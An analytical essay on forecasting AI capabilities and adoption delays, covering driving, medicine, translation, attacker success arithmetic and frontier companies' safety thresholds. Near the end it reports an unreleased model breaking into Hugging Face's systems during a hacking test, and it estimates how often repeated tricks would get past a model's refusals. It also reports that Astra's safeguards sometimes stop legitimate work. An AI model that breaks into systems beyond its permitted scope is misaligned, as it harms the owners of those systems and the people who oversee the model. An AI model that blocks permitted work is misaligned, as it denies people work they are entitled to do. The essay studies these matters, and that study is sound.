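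So forecasters probably have tended to underestimate test scores recently. Grey and Segerie (2025), in *The AI Risk Spectrum*, make the broader claim that capabilities in general often emerge faster than experts expect, but that doesn't hold for laundry or for reading every kind of scan. Tests are also over-represented among the forecasts that can be scored. Narayanan and Kapoor (2025), in the Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI as Normal Technology*, point out that forecasters need unambiguous outcomes and therefore choose narrow skills such as passing exams. One question on the forecasting site Metaculus defines "human-machine intelligence parity" by exam questions in mathematics, physics and computer science. Forecasters there gave it a 95% chance by 2040, but we can infer little from that about whether a machine could do anybody's job.

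The direction of the error also varies with the type of forecaster. The two car executives were too early, and the three best-known sceptical claims, by Bar-Hillel, Levy and Murnane, and Brooks, were all too late. But the same person can err in both directions. In 2018 Brooks also forecast that electric cars would make up 30% of American car sales no earlier than 2027. Enthusiasts thought that very pessimistic, but the share was only 8.9% in the third quarter of 2024, and Brooks now says he was "way too optimistic". Expertise helps less than one might hope. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026), a RAND review drafted mostly by language models and checked by people, cites a study of 95 predictions about human-level AI. The study could not distinguish experts' predictions from those of non-experts, or from earlier predictions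 that had already failed.

Sorting the forecasts by decade adds little. The three from before 2000 that gave a date were all at least seven years too early, while those made since 2016 erred in both directions. But a forecast from 1970 has had more than fifty years to go wrong, so the size of the older errors is no evidence that forecasters have improved.

### Explanations that fit some cases and fail others

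Radiologists are the clearest example of a job that contains more than the task in the forecast. Reading scans takes up about a third of a hospital radiologist's day, and demand for scans has grown, so better software did not reduce the number of radiologists. The number of American interpreters and translators also grew, by nearly a quarter between 2014 and 2024, although translators spend most of their day on the task that machines have learned and, by the same reasoning, should have lost their jobs quickly. Narayanan and Kapoor do name translators among the few occupations with substantial job losses, but the harm appeared as slower job growth and lower pay. The mix of tasks in a job is therefore a fair guide to who is exposed to automation, though it doesn't reliably predict whether employment will fall. It also can't explain why radiologists still check nearly every scan that software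 reads, since reading scans is the task that was forecast to be automated.

Rare situations explain much of the delay in driving. Robot cars turned left across traffic in 2007, and in November 2026 a Waymo car still misunderstood a police car that was deliberately slowing traffic. Narayanan and Kapoor compare this with AlphaZero, a program that learned chess in hours by playing against itself. Driverless cars improved in a similar loop, in which better software allowed more realistic driving, which produced better data. But each round had to take place on real roads, where safety limited how much driving the companies could add, so the process took more than two decades. (Showing that the cars were safe also required a great many miles.)

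Rare errors delay unsupervised use mainly where a single one can injure somebody. Machines still get rare meanings wrong when translating, as Bar-Hillel expected, but people rely on them every day for hotel reviews because a mistake there does little harm. First-generation mammography software failed instead because it constantly made mistakes on ordinary images.

The law often delays automation. Templeton's London taxis are waiting for a permit, and American public insurance pays for a scan only if a physician does the final reading. Regulators also have reasons not to go by averages alone. Schneier, in *AI vs. Human Drivers*, discusses the argument that a drug company can't skip the rules for testing a cancer drug by arguing that patients would die of cancer anyway. On this view, a car company can't excuse a death its cars cause by pointing to the deaths they prevent.

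However, payment rules can also speed up adoption. After Medicare raised its payment for mammography software, American radiologists soon used it on most screening mammograms, although it didn't help. Legal delay is a convincing explanation for a missed forecast only when a working machine already exists. Nissan's forecast would have failed even with a permit, because Nissan had no car that could drive itself through a city.

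Forecasters with something to sell have an obvious reason to name early dates, and Musk's record is the best example. But Schwartz, a physician with no product, was at least 24 years too early about computers in medicine, while IBM, which had a lot to sell, released its first Watson health products on schedule. IBM controlled the release date and had set a low standard for success. A commercial interest is therefore a reason to read a forecast's wording closely, but not a way to work out how many years to add to its date. Nor does a company's spending on AI independently confirm its forecasts, because, as Sarma and colleagues point out, the companies that spend the most often have the most aggressive timelines.

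Dostert and Bar-Hillel made opposite errors from the same assumption, that people would have to write down what a translator knows. Translation systems eventually succeeded by learning from text instead. Levy and Murnane repeated Bar-Hillel's mistake with driving. This assumption is the only one of the explanations that accounts for large errors in both directions, and it covers most of the failures before about 2012. It does not explain Hinton's error, because he named the right method in 2016 and his forecast was still too early.

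Whether a forecast counts as wrong can depend on how people later interpret it. Hinton said in 2025 that he had been talking only about image analysis. Brooks has added a category called "hemming and hawing" to his yearly scorecard, for cases where something he thought was far off seems to have happened but people are still involved behind the scenes. The category is reasonable, but it lets him avoid marking his taxi forecast as wrong. Tests can change too. Costa describes a score as the joint product of the model, the version of the test, the instructions, the computing budget and the judge, so a change in any of these can move the date on which a model passes. Shifting criteria can't explain the error in the virology forecast. The experts had one test and one clear standard, and their forecasts were still at least five years too late.

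### Are adoption delays getting shorter?

Narayanan and Kapoor think the delays between a capability and its effects will persist however good the models become. They argue that inventing a method, developing products from it and getting people to adopt those products each have their own speed limit. Their main precedent is electricity. Nearly 40 years after Edison's first central power station, electric motors had made little difference to measured productivity, because factory owners gained little from them until they rebuilt their factories around production lines and changed how people worked. Organisations now have to make similar changes to benefit from AI, and much of what they know isn't written down anywhere a model could learn it. Narayanan and Kapoor don't claim that AI is unimportant. *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* says that "normal" doesn't mean mundane or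 predictable, and gives the car and social media as examples.

The records company Epic built a tool to predict sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. It looked accurate in the company's own tests, but in hospitals it missed two-thirds of cases and overwhelmed doctors with false alarms. One input in the company's tests was whether a doctor had already prescribed antibiotics, so the tool was partly "predicting" sepsis that a doctor had already noticed.

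Others argue that general models remove some of these obstacles, because people can use them without waiting for an institution to buy anything. AI Futures Project's *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology* describes a doctor who, like growing numbers of his colleagues, asks a chatbot to check his treatment plans for problems. ChatGPT had 100 million users within two months of its launch. Epoch AI's *After the ChatGPT Moment* concludes that AI is spreading faster than most technologies in history, and that new technologies in general now spread faster than old ones did.

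Narayanan and Kapoor reply that counting users exaggerates the change. In August 2024, 40% of American adults used generative AI, but it accounted for only 0.5% to 3.5% of working hours. They add that trying a free chatbot is much easier than buying a personal computer was in the 1980s. The 2024 figures are more than two years old, and use has certainly grown since.

The cases allow a rough comparison of the delays themselves:

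| Case | Early success | First regular use | Delay (years) | Who checks the machine |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MYCIN, advice on antibiotics | 1979, blinded test | Never | None to measure | Nobody used it |
| Driverless taxis | 2007, race in a mock town | 2020, a suburb of Phoenix | 13 | Nobody in the car |
| Translated phone calls | 2009, phone app | 2024, a popular phone | 15 | Nobody |
| Chest X-rays | 2017, CheXNet | 2022, certification of ChestLink | 5 | Nobody, for the few it clears as normal |
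| Advice to clinicians from a general model | 2024, release of GPT-4o | 2025, clinics in Kenya | Under 1 | The clinician |

The delays get shorter, but the machines are also given less responsibility. A driverless taxi has to handle everything on the street, ChestLink cleared about 8% of the X-rays in a Danish test, and a Kenyan clinician can ignore most of the model's advice. The delays are also measured from different starting points, since a race in a mock town comes much earlier in development than the release of a finished model.

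General models have shortened the work of building a product. INTERNIST-1 took about fifteen person-years to build, whereas the Kenyan clinics could send their notes to a model that already existed. Narayanan and Kapoor accept this for some fields, and say that language models have made a translation program relatively trivial to develop. They deny that the same holds for work where errors have serious consequences and simulation is difficult. The medical cases support them. The Swedish mammography trial had to wait two years to count the cancers that appeared after a clear result, and a better model would not have shortened that wait.

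Revenue is the strongest evidence for the faster view. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* estimates that OpenAI and Anthropic had combined annualised revenue of about $6.4 billion at the end of 2024. A year later, the figure for those two companies and xAI was $30.4 billion, nearly five times as much. Forecasters in the AI Digest survey expected unusually fast progress but still underestimated revenue. They started from an outdated figure of $4.7 billion, and many expected it to double or triple, but tripling even the correct figure gives only $19.2 billion.

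Anthropic grew even faster in 2026. *The tables have turned on AI sceptics*, a forum post, reports that the company tripled its revenue in a single quarter, a rate that would mean an 80-fold increase over a year. No company could keep that up for long, but according to the post, even growth above 100% a year is very unusual for a company that already earns several billion dollars.

Revenue shows that customers want AI, but not that they let it work unsupervised or that it helps them as much as they think. American insurers and Medicare paid for mammography software for years, although it found no extra cancers. Sarma and colleagues describe a randomised trial by METR in which experienced programmers believed that AI tools had made them 20% faster, when the tools had made them 19% slower. Those tools dated from early 2025 and current ones are far better, but the trial shows that users' impressions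 can be as unreliable a guide as revenue. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* finds measurable productivity gains in narrow tasks, but only early, mixed evidence of gains across whole economies.

The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel has suggested that AI models become more impressive at the rate optimists predict, but more useful at the slower rate sceptics predict. Epoch AI thinks the 2025 survey results largely support this, except possibly on revenue. The cases also support it for work where mistakes can injure people. For work where a person can easily check or ignore the output, such as drafting a translation, the dates sceptics predicted now look too late.

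Both sides also make claims that none of these cases can test. AI Futures Project expects AI to begin improving itself within two to ten years, and to become so capable that past delays stop being a guide. No system in the table improved itself in this way. Narayanan and Kapoor expect the economic effects to take decades, and ChatGPT is only four years old. Earlier evidence would come from how long regulators and insurers take to let general models act without a human check after the models pass realistic trials. Driverless taxis took 13 years to get from the mock town to paying passengers. If software for reading scans or renewing prescriptions gets from a successful trial to routine unsupervised use within two or three years in several countries, it will be hard to argue that better models leave the delays unchanged.

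## What changes when the forecast task is a dangerous one

Many of the delays in automating medicine, driving and translation came from people who could refuse the technology, such as regulators, insurers and customers who didn't trust the output. Regulators and insurers can keep a working machine out of hospitals for years. Someone who breaks into a company's computers doesn't need approval from any of these people. An attacker can also use a tool that usually fails, as long as each attempt takes little effort and nobody traces the failures.

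So the 13 years between robot cars driving in a mock town and carrying their first paying passengers are a poor guide to how quickly attackers will use a new capability. Some other obstacles do apply to attackers.

### Obstacles that remain

Grey and Segerie write that one motivated person with AI's help might be able to do what used to take a team of experts and significant resources. That is plausible where the main obstacle was a lack of expertise. But OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025), the company's rules for handling dangerous capabilities, lists physical barriers to building a nuclear weapon, such as getting fissile material and specialised equipment, which a chatbot can't supply. Biology is somewhere in between, since beginners in a laboratory need practical skill as well as good advice.

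Attackers also face defenders, such as software companies that can use the same models to find and repair weaknesses first. Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) gives automated defence as a reason not to require the tightest security for models that are good at hacking, but warns that defences against certain biological and chemical threats are difficult to build.

Developers also try to block harmful use, which causes delays that ordinary users seldom face. Blocking works only while the developer controls the model. Google DeepMind points out that someone who obtains a model's weights, the numbers that training produces, may be able to remove its safeguards.

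### Fifty attempts or ten steps

If each attempt succeeds with probability p, and the attempts are independent, the chance of at least one success in n attempts is

1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

If each attempt independently has a 5% chance of success, the chance of at least one success in 50 attempts is 1 − 0.95⁵⁰, or about 92%. A burglar might therefore be satisfied with a tool that opened one lock in twenty, although no regulator would license a car that completed so few of its trips.

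A long project is less likely to succeed than any one of its steps. If it has k necessary steps and each independently succeeds with probability s, one full run succeeds with probability sᵏ. With ten steps at 90% each, that is 0.9¹⁰, or about 35%.

Which formula matters more depends on how soon the attacker notices a failure. An attacker who notices each failure at once and can try every step up to three times gets through a step 99.9% of the time and through all ten 99% of the time. If failures show up only at the end, each try means repeating all ten steps, and the chance that at least one of three tries succeeds is 72%.

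Attempts are often not independent, though. Suppose the 5% arises because one company in twenty uses a program with a flaw that the attacker's tool can exploit. Fifty attempts on one company then have a 5% chance of success, not 92%, because they all depend on whether that company has the flaw. Fifty attempts on different companies have a 92% chance of at least one success, unless the companies all use the same program. In that case the chance is 5% again, but an attacker who gets into one company gets into all fifty.

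The risk of being caught also limits the number of attempts. If each attempt has a 5% chance of success and a 10% chance of ending in arrest, the attacker succeeds before being arrested at most a third of the time (5 ÷ 15), however many attempts they planned. If the chance of arrest is 1%, they succeed at most five times out of six.

The same arithmetic applies to safeguards. According to OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026), Astra refused 91.5% of forbidden requests in tests designed to trick it into helping with hacking, compared with 59% for its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. If every trick had an independent 8.5% chance of working, someone who tried twenty would have an 83% chance of getting through at least once. The real figure is probably lower, because some tricks may never work, OpenAI has further filters behind the refusals, and it makes the model stricter for accounts that look risky.

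### Software and laboratories

Hacking is closer to the first formula. A program that exploits a flaw either works or doesn't, usually within seconds, and an attacker can practise on a private copy of the target without anyone noticing. Astra scored 100% on ExploitBench, which measures whether a model can turn known flaws into working attacks. Because Astra might have seen the answers in training, OpenAI built a new version of the test from 20 serious flaws disclosed between June and August 2026. While working on these, Astra also found and used two unreported flaws.

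On a real network, unlike a practice copy, failed attempts leave traces and the owner may fix the flaw between attempts. The 92% figure therefore applies better to the work an attacker does on their own computer than to the break-in itself.

Laboratory work is closer to the second formula. An experiment can take days to fail, and the experimenter may not know which of a dozen things went wrong. Materials cost money, and reordering them may attract attention. A forecaster should therefore expect a shorter gap between test scores and harmful use in hacking than in biology, even if scores rise equally fast in both.

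### How to write the question

Parry and colleagues' survey about the laboratory trial is a good model because they asked separately about the novices' results and an actual outbreak. They also asked how the risk would change if a later trial gave different results. If 25% of the AI group and only 5% of the internet group succeeded, the forecasters' median estimate of a major outbreak in 2028 rose from 0.3% to 0.7%. The estimate only roughly doubled even though the AI group's success rate was five times the internet group's, presumably because so many obstacles come after the laboratory.

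The record in the other fields suggests further rules. Each step and each stage needs its own question, because the same person can predict too late a date for passing a test and too early a date for practical use. Each question should specify the version of the test, who marks it, who makes up the human baseline and what tools those people have. Forecasters should give a probability for each year instead of a single date, so that scoring can begin after one year. Somebody should also arrange to run the test, as several of the 2016 survey's questions remain unscored because nobody ran the tests they depend on.

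The questions below are about a harmless task, repairing a broken washing machine. The probabilities are one imaginary forecaster's estimates that each event will happen by the end of the year shown.

| Step and stage | Counts as "yes" if | 2027 | 2028 | 2029 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Diagnosis: test parity | From photos, sounds and the owner's description, an AI system names the faulty part in as many of 200 new cases as the median of ten professional repairers | 70% | 85% | 92% |
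| Ordering: unsupervised use | The system orders the right part for at least 95 of 100 machines, with nobody checking | 45% | 65% | 78% |
| Fitting, with AI advice | At least half of 100 beginners, handed the right part, get the machine through a wash without a leak | 35% | 45% | 55% |
| Whole repair, with AI advice | At least half of 100 beginners do this starting from a broken machine with an unknown fault | 20% | 30% | 40% |
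| Uplift | In a randomised trial, the success rate for the whole repair is at least 10 percentage points higher with AI and the internet than with the internet alone | 50% | 60% | 65% |

The fourth row has to be less likely than the third, because the whole repair includes fitting the part. Suppose beginners with AI find the fault 80% of the time, order the right part in 90% of those cases and fit it in 60% of those. Then 0.8 × 0.9 × 0.6, or 43%, complete the repair, so the third question resolves "yes" and the fourth "no". But if the part is wrong, the machine still won't work, so its owner knows to try again. A second independent try at diagnosis and ordering would raise the total to 55% and change the fourth answer to "yes". If the AI system repeated its first mistake, the second try would raise the total by much less.

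For the last question, suppose that 30% of beginners succeed with only the internet. To have an 80% chance of detecting a difference between 30% and 43%, the trial needs about 210 people in each group, which is a lot of washing machines. The question should also state what happens if nobody runs the trial. (The fairest answer is to cancel it.)

If only the diagnosis question has resolved "yes" by the end of 2027, the average Brier score for that column is 0.14. The uplift question adds the most to that score, so after one year the forecaster knows where to look for the mistake. For a dangerous task, researchers can replace the steps with harmless substitutes, as in the laboratory trial.

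### Thresholds that companies have set

AI developers need forecasts of this kind because many have promised to act when their models reach certain capabilities. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* lists twelve companies with such policies. Most name a dangerous level of capability and compare it with the results of tests. Three of the leading companies describe their thresholds for helping non-experts with biological weapons as follows:

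| Company | Threshold | Compared with |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, "High" | "Meaningful" help for people with basic training in creating known threats | Tools available in 2021 |
| Anthropic | "Significant" help for people with a basic technical background | Not stated |
| Google DeepMind | Help for people with low to medium resources that adds expected harm "at severe scale" | A world without generative AI |

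None of these thresholds contains a number, so predicting when a company will announce that it has crossed one means predicting how the company will judge its model as well as what the model can do. The baselines also differ from the one in the laboratory trial, where the control group could use the internet as it was in 2025. A model could offer no advantage over that and still be a big improvement on the tools available in 2021.

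The thresholds for AI research are more exact. OpenAI's "Critical" level includes a model that produces a new generation of models in a fifth of the time it took in 2024, sustained for several months. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) sets a threshold at twice the normal rate of progress, which applies if the company observes that rate or expects it, so a forecast is enough to meet it.

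### Plans for an early arrival

The companies once had firmer plans in case a model reached a threshold early. Anthropic originally kept a fixed six-fold buffer between the models it had tested and the danger level. It dropped the number in 2024 because it thought the science of testing was too immature to determine how large the buffer should be. It also admits that it can't yet specify in detail which tests it will use to decide whether a model has crossed a threshold. According to GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, some of the company's former commitments are now recommendations for the whole industry, though it still promises to keep its main biological safeguards whatever its competitors do.

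Google DeepMind sets "alert thresholds" to warn it when a model might reach a critical level before the next full assessment. This is sensible, but the company can move a threshold if it decides that the model is still far from dangerous, and it may wait until the model gets there to choose the safeguards. In 2024 Google DeepMind wrote that if a model reached its thresholds before the safeguards were ready, it would pause work or add other protections. Under the 2026 version of its framework, a model that could help people cause harm needs adequate safeguards against misuse before outside release, but not before further development. *Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, an outside review, welcomes the new lower alert levels but criticises the company's reliance on its own judgement.

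Public bodies have mostly chosen thresholds that are easier to measure. The EU's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses a systemic risk if training it took more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations. Developers can tell in advance whether a model will cross that threshold, but it is only a rough guide to what the model can do. The EU's voluntary code of practice, published in 2025, is closer to the method above. Companies that sign it define measurable levels of risk, including at least one they haven't reached, and estimate when they will reach it. They can give the estimate as a range of dates or a probability distribution.

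*OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* notes that in April 2025 OpenAI had not specified safeguards for a model that reached the Critical capability level. The company expected to update its rules before any model got that far. If one got there sooner, the rule was to "halt further development" until OpenAI had specified the safeguards.

In February 2026, OpenAI released the first model it treated as High in cybersecurity. On 7 August, it announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it could not rule out a Critical level in Astra. It paused the work on Astra that did not meet new security controls. According to *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), it also stopped one kind of training on its latest models for two weeks and kept its largest planned run on hold. It restarted a large run on 28 August, and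 on 1 September it concluded that Astra was Critical but safe enough to release. At the end of September, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* described the new framework as still in progress.

The model therefore arrived before the plan for it, less than seven months after the previous threshold. OpenAI made considerable sacrifices to slow down, but it stopped only some of the work. It also explained what a Critical model's safeguards had to achieve in the same post where it judged Astra's good enough, so outsiders had no earlier standard to compare them with.

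### False alarms and late warnings

One objection to acting early is that test scores cause false alarms. Forecasters who treated the virology test as a sign of what novices could do would have greatly overestimated the results of the laboratory trial. Anthropic has given less weight to one of its early thresholds, for models that can copy themselves and survive without help, after deciding that the original level did not justify stronger safeguards.

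False alarms also harm people. Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026) reported that OpenAI warned Astra's safeguards would sometimes slow or stop legitimate work, including work unrelated to security. Some of the people delayed are defenders trying to fix the flaws that attackers would use. OpenAI estimates that monitoring alone adds about 20% to the computing cost of the monitored activity.

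Waiting for real-world evidence has the opposite problem, because the evidence may be the harm itself. In the summer of 2026, another unreleased OpenAI model broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, according to Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026). The model was taking a hacking test at the time, and no criminal was involved.

A rough calculation supports acting early. OpenAI counts hundreds of billions of dollars in damage as severe harm. Suppose a delay costs $500 million and would halve the chance of a $200 billion disaster. The delay is worth it if that chance is above 0.5%, since 0.5% × ½ × $200 billion is $500 million. Just above that threshold, about 199 of every 200 such alarms would be about disasters that would not have happened, and the company would still be right to act on every one. But the argument depends on telling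 0.5% from 0.1%, which the biosecurity surveys suggest even experts do badly.

A developer can avoid part of the dilemma by matching the response to the evidence. A high test score is enough reason to restrict a few risky functions and order a more realistic study, but a long halt needs more evidence. OpenAI already follows automated tests with what it calls "deep dives", which can include laboratory studies. This works well for hacking, because experts can have a model attack a real browser in a sealed environment and get an answer quickly. OpenAI relied partly on this kind of test to reach its conclusion about Astra.

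Realistic studies take much longer in biology. By the time the results of the 2025 laboratory trial came out, newer models were giving better advice. A company that wants such results before it releases a model has to start recruiting beginners while the model is still in training, when it has only a forecast to help it decide whether the trial is worth running.
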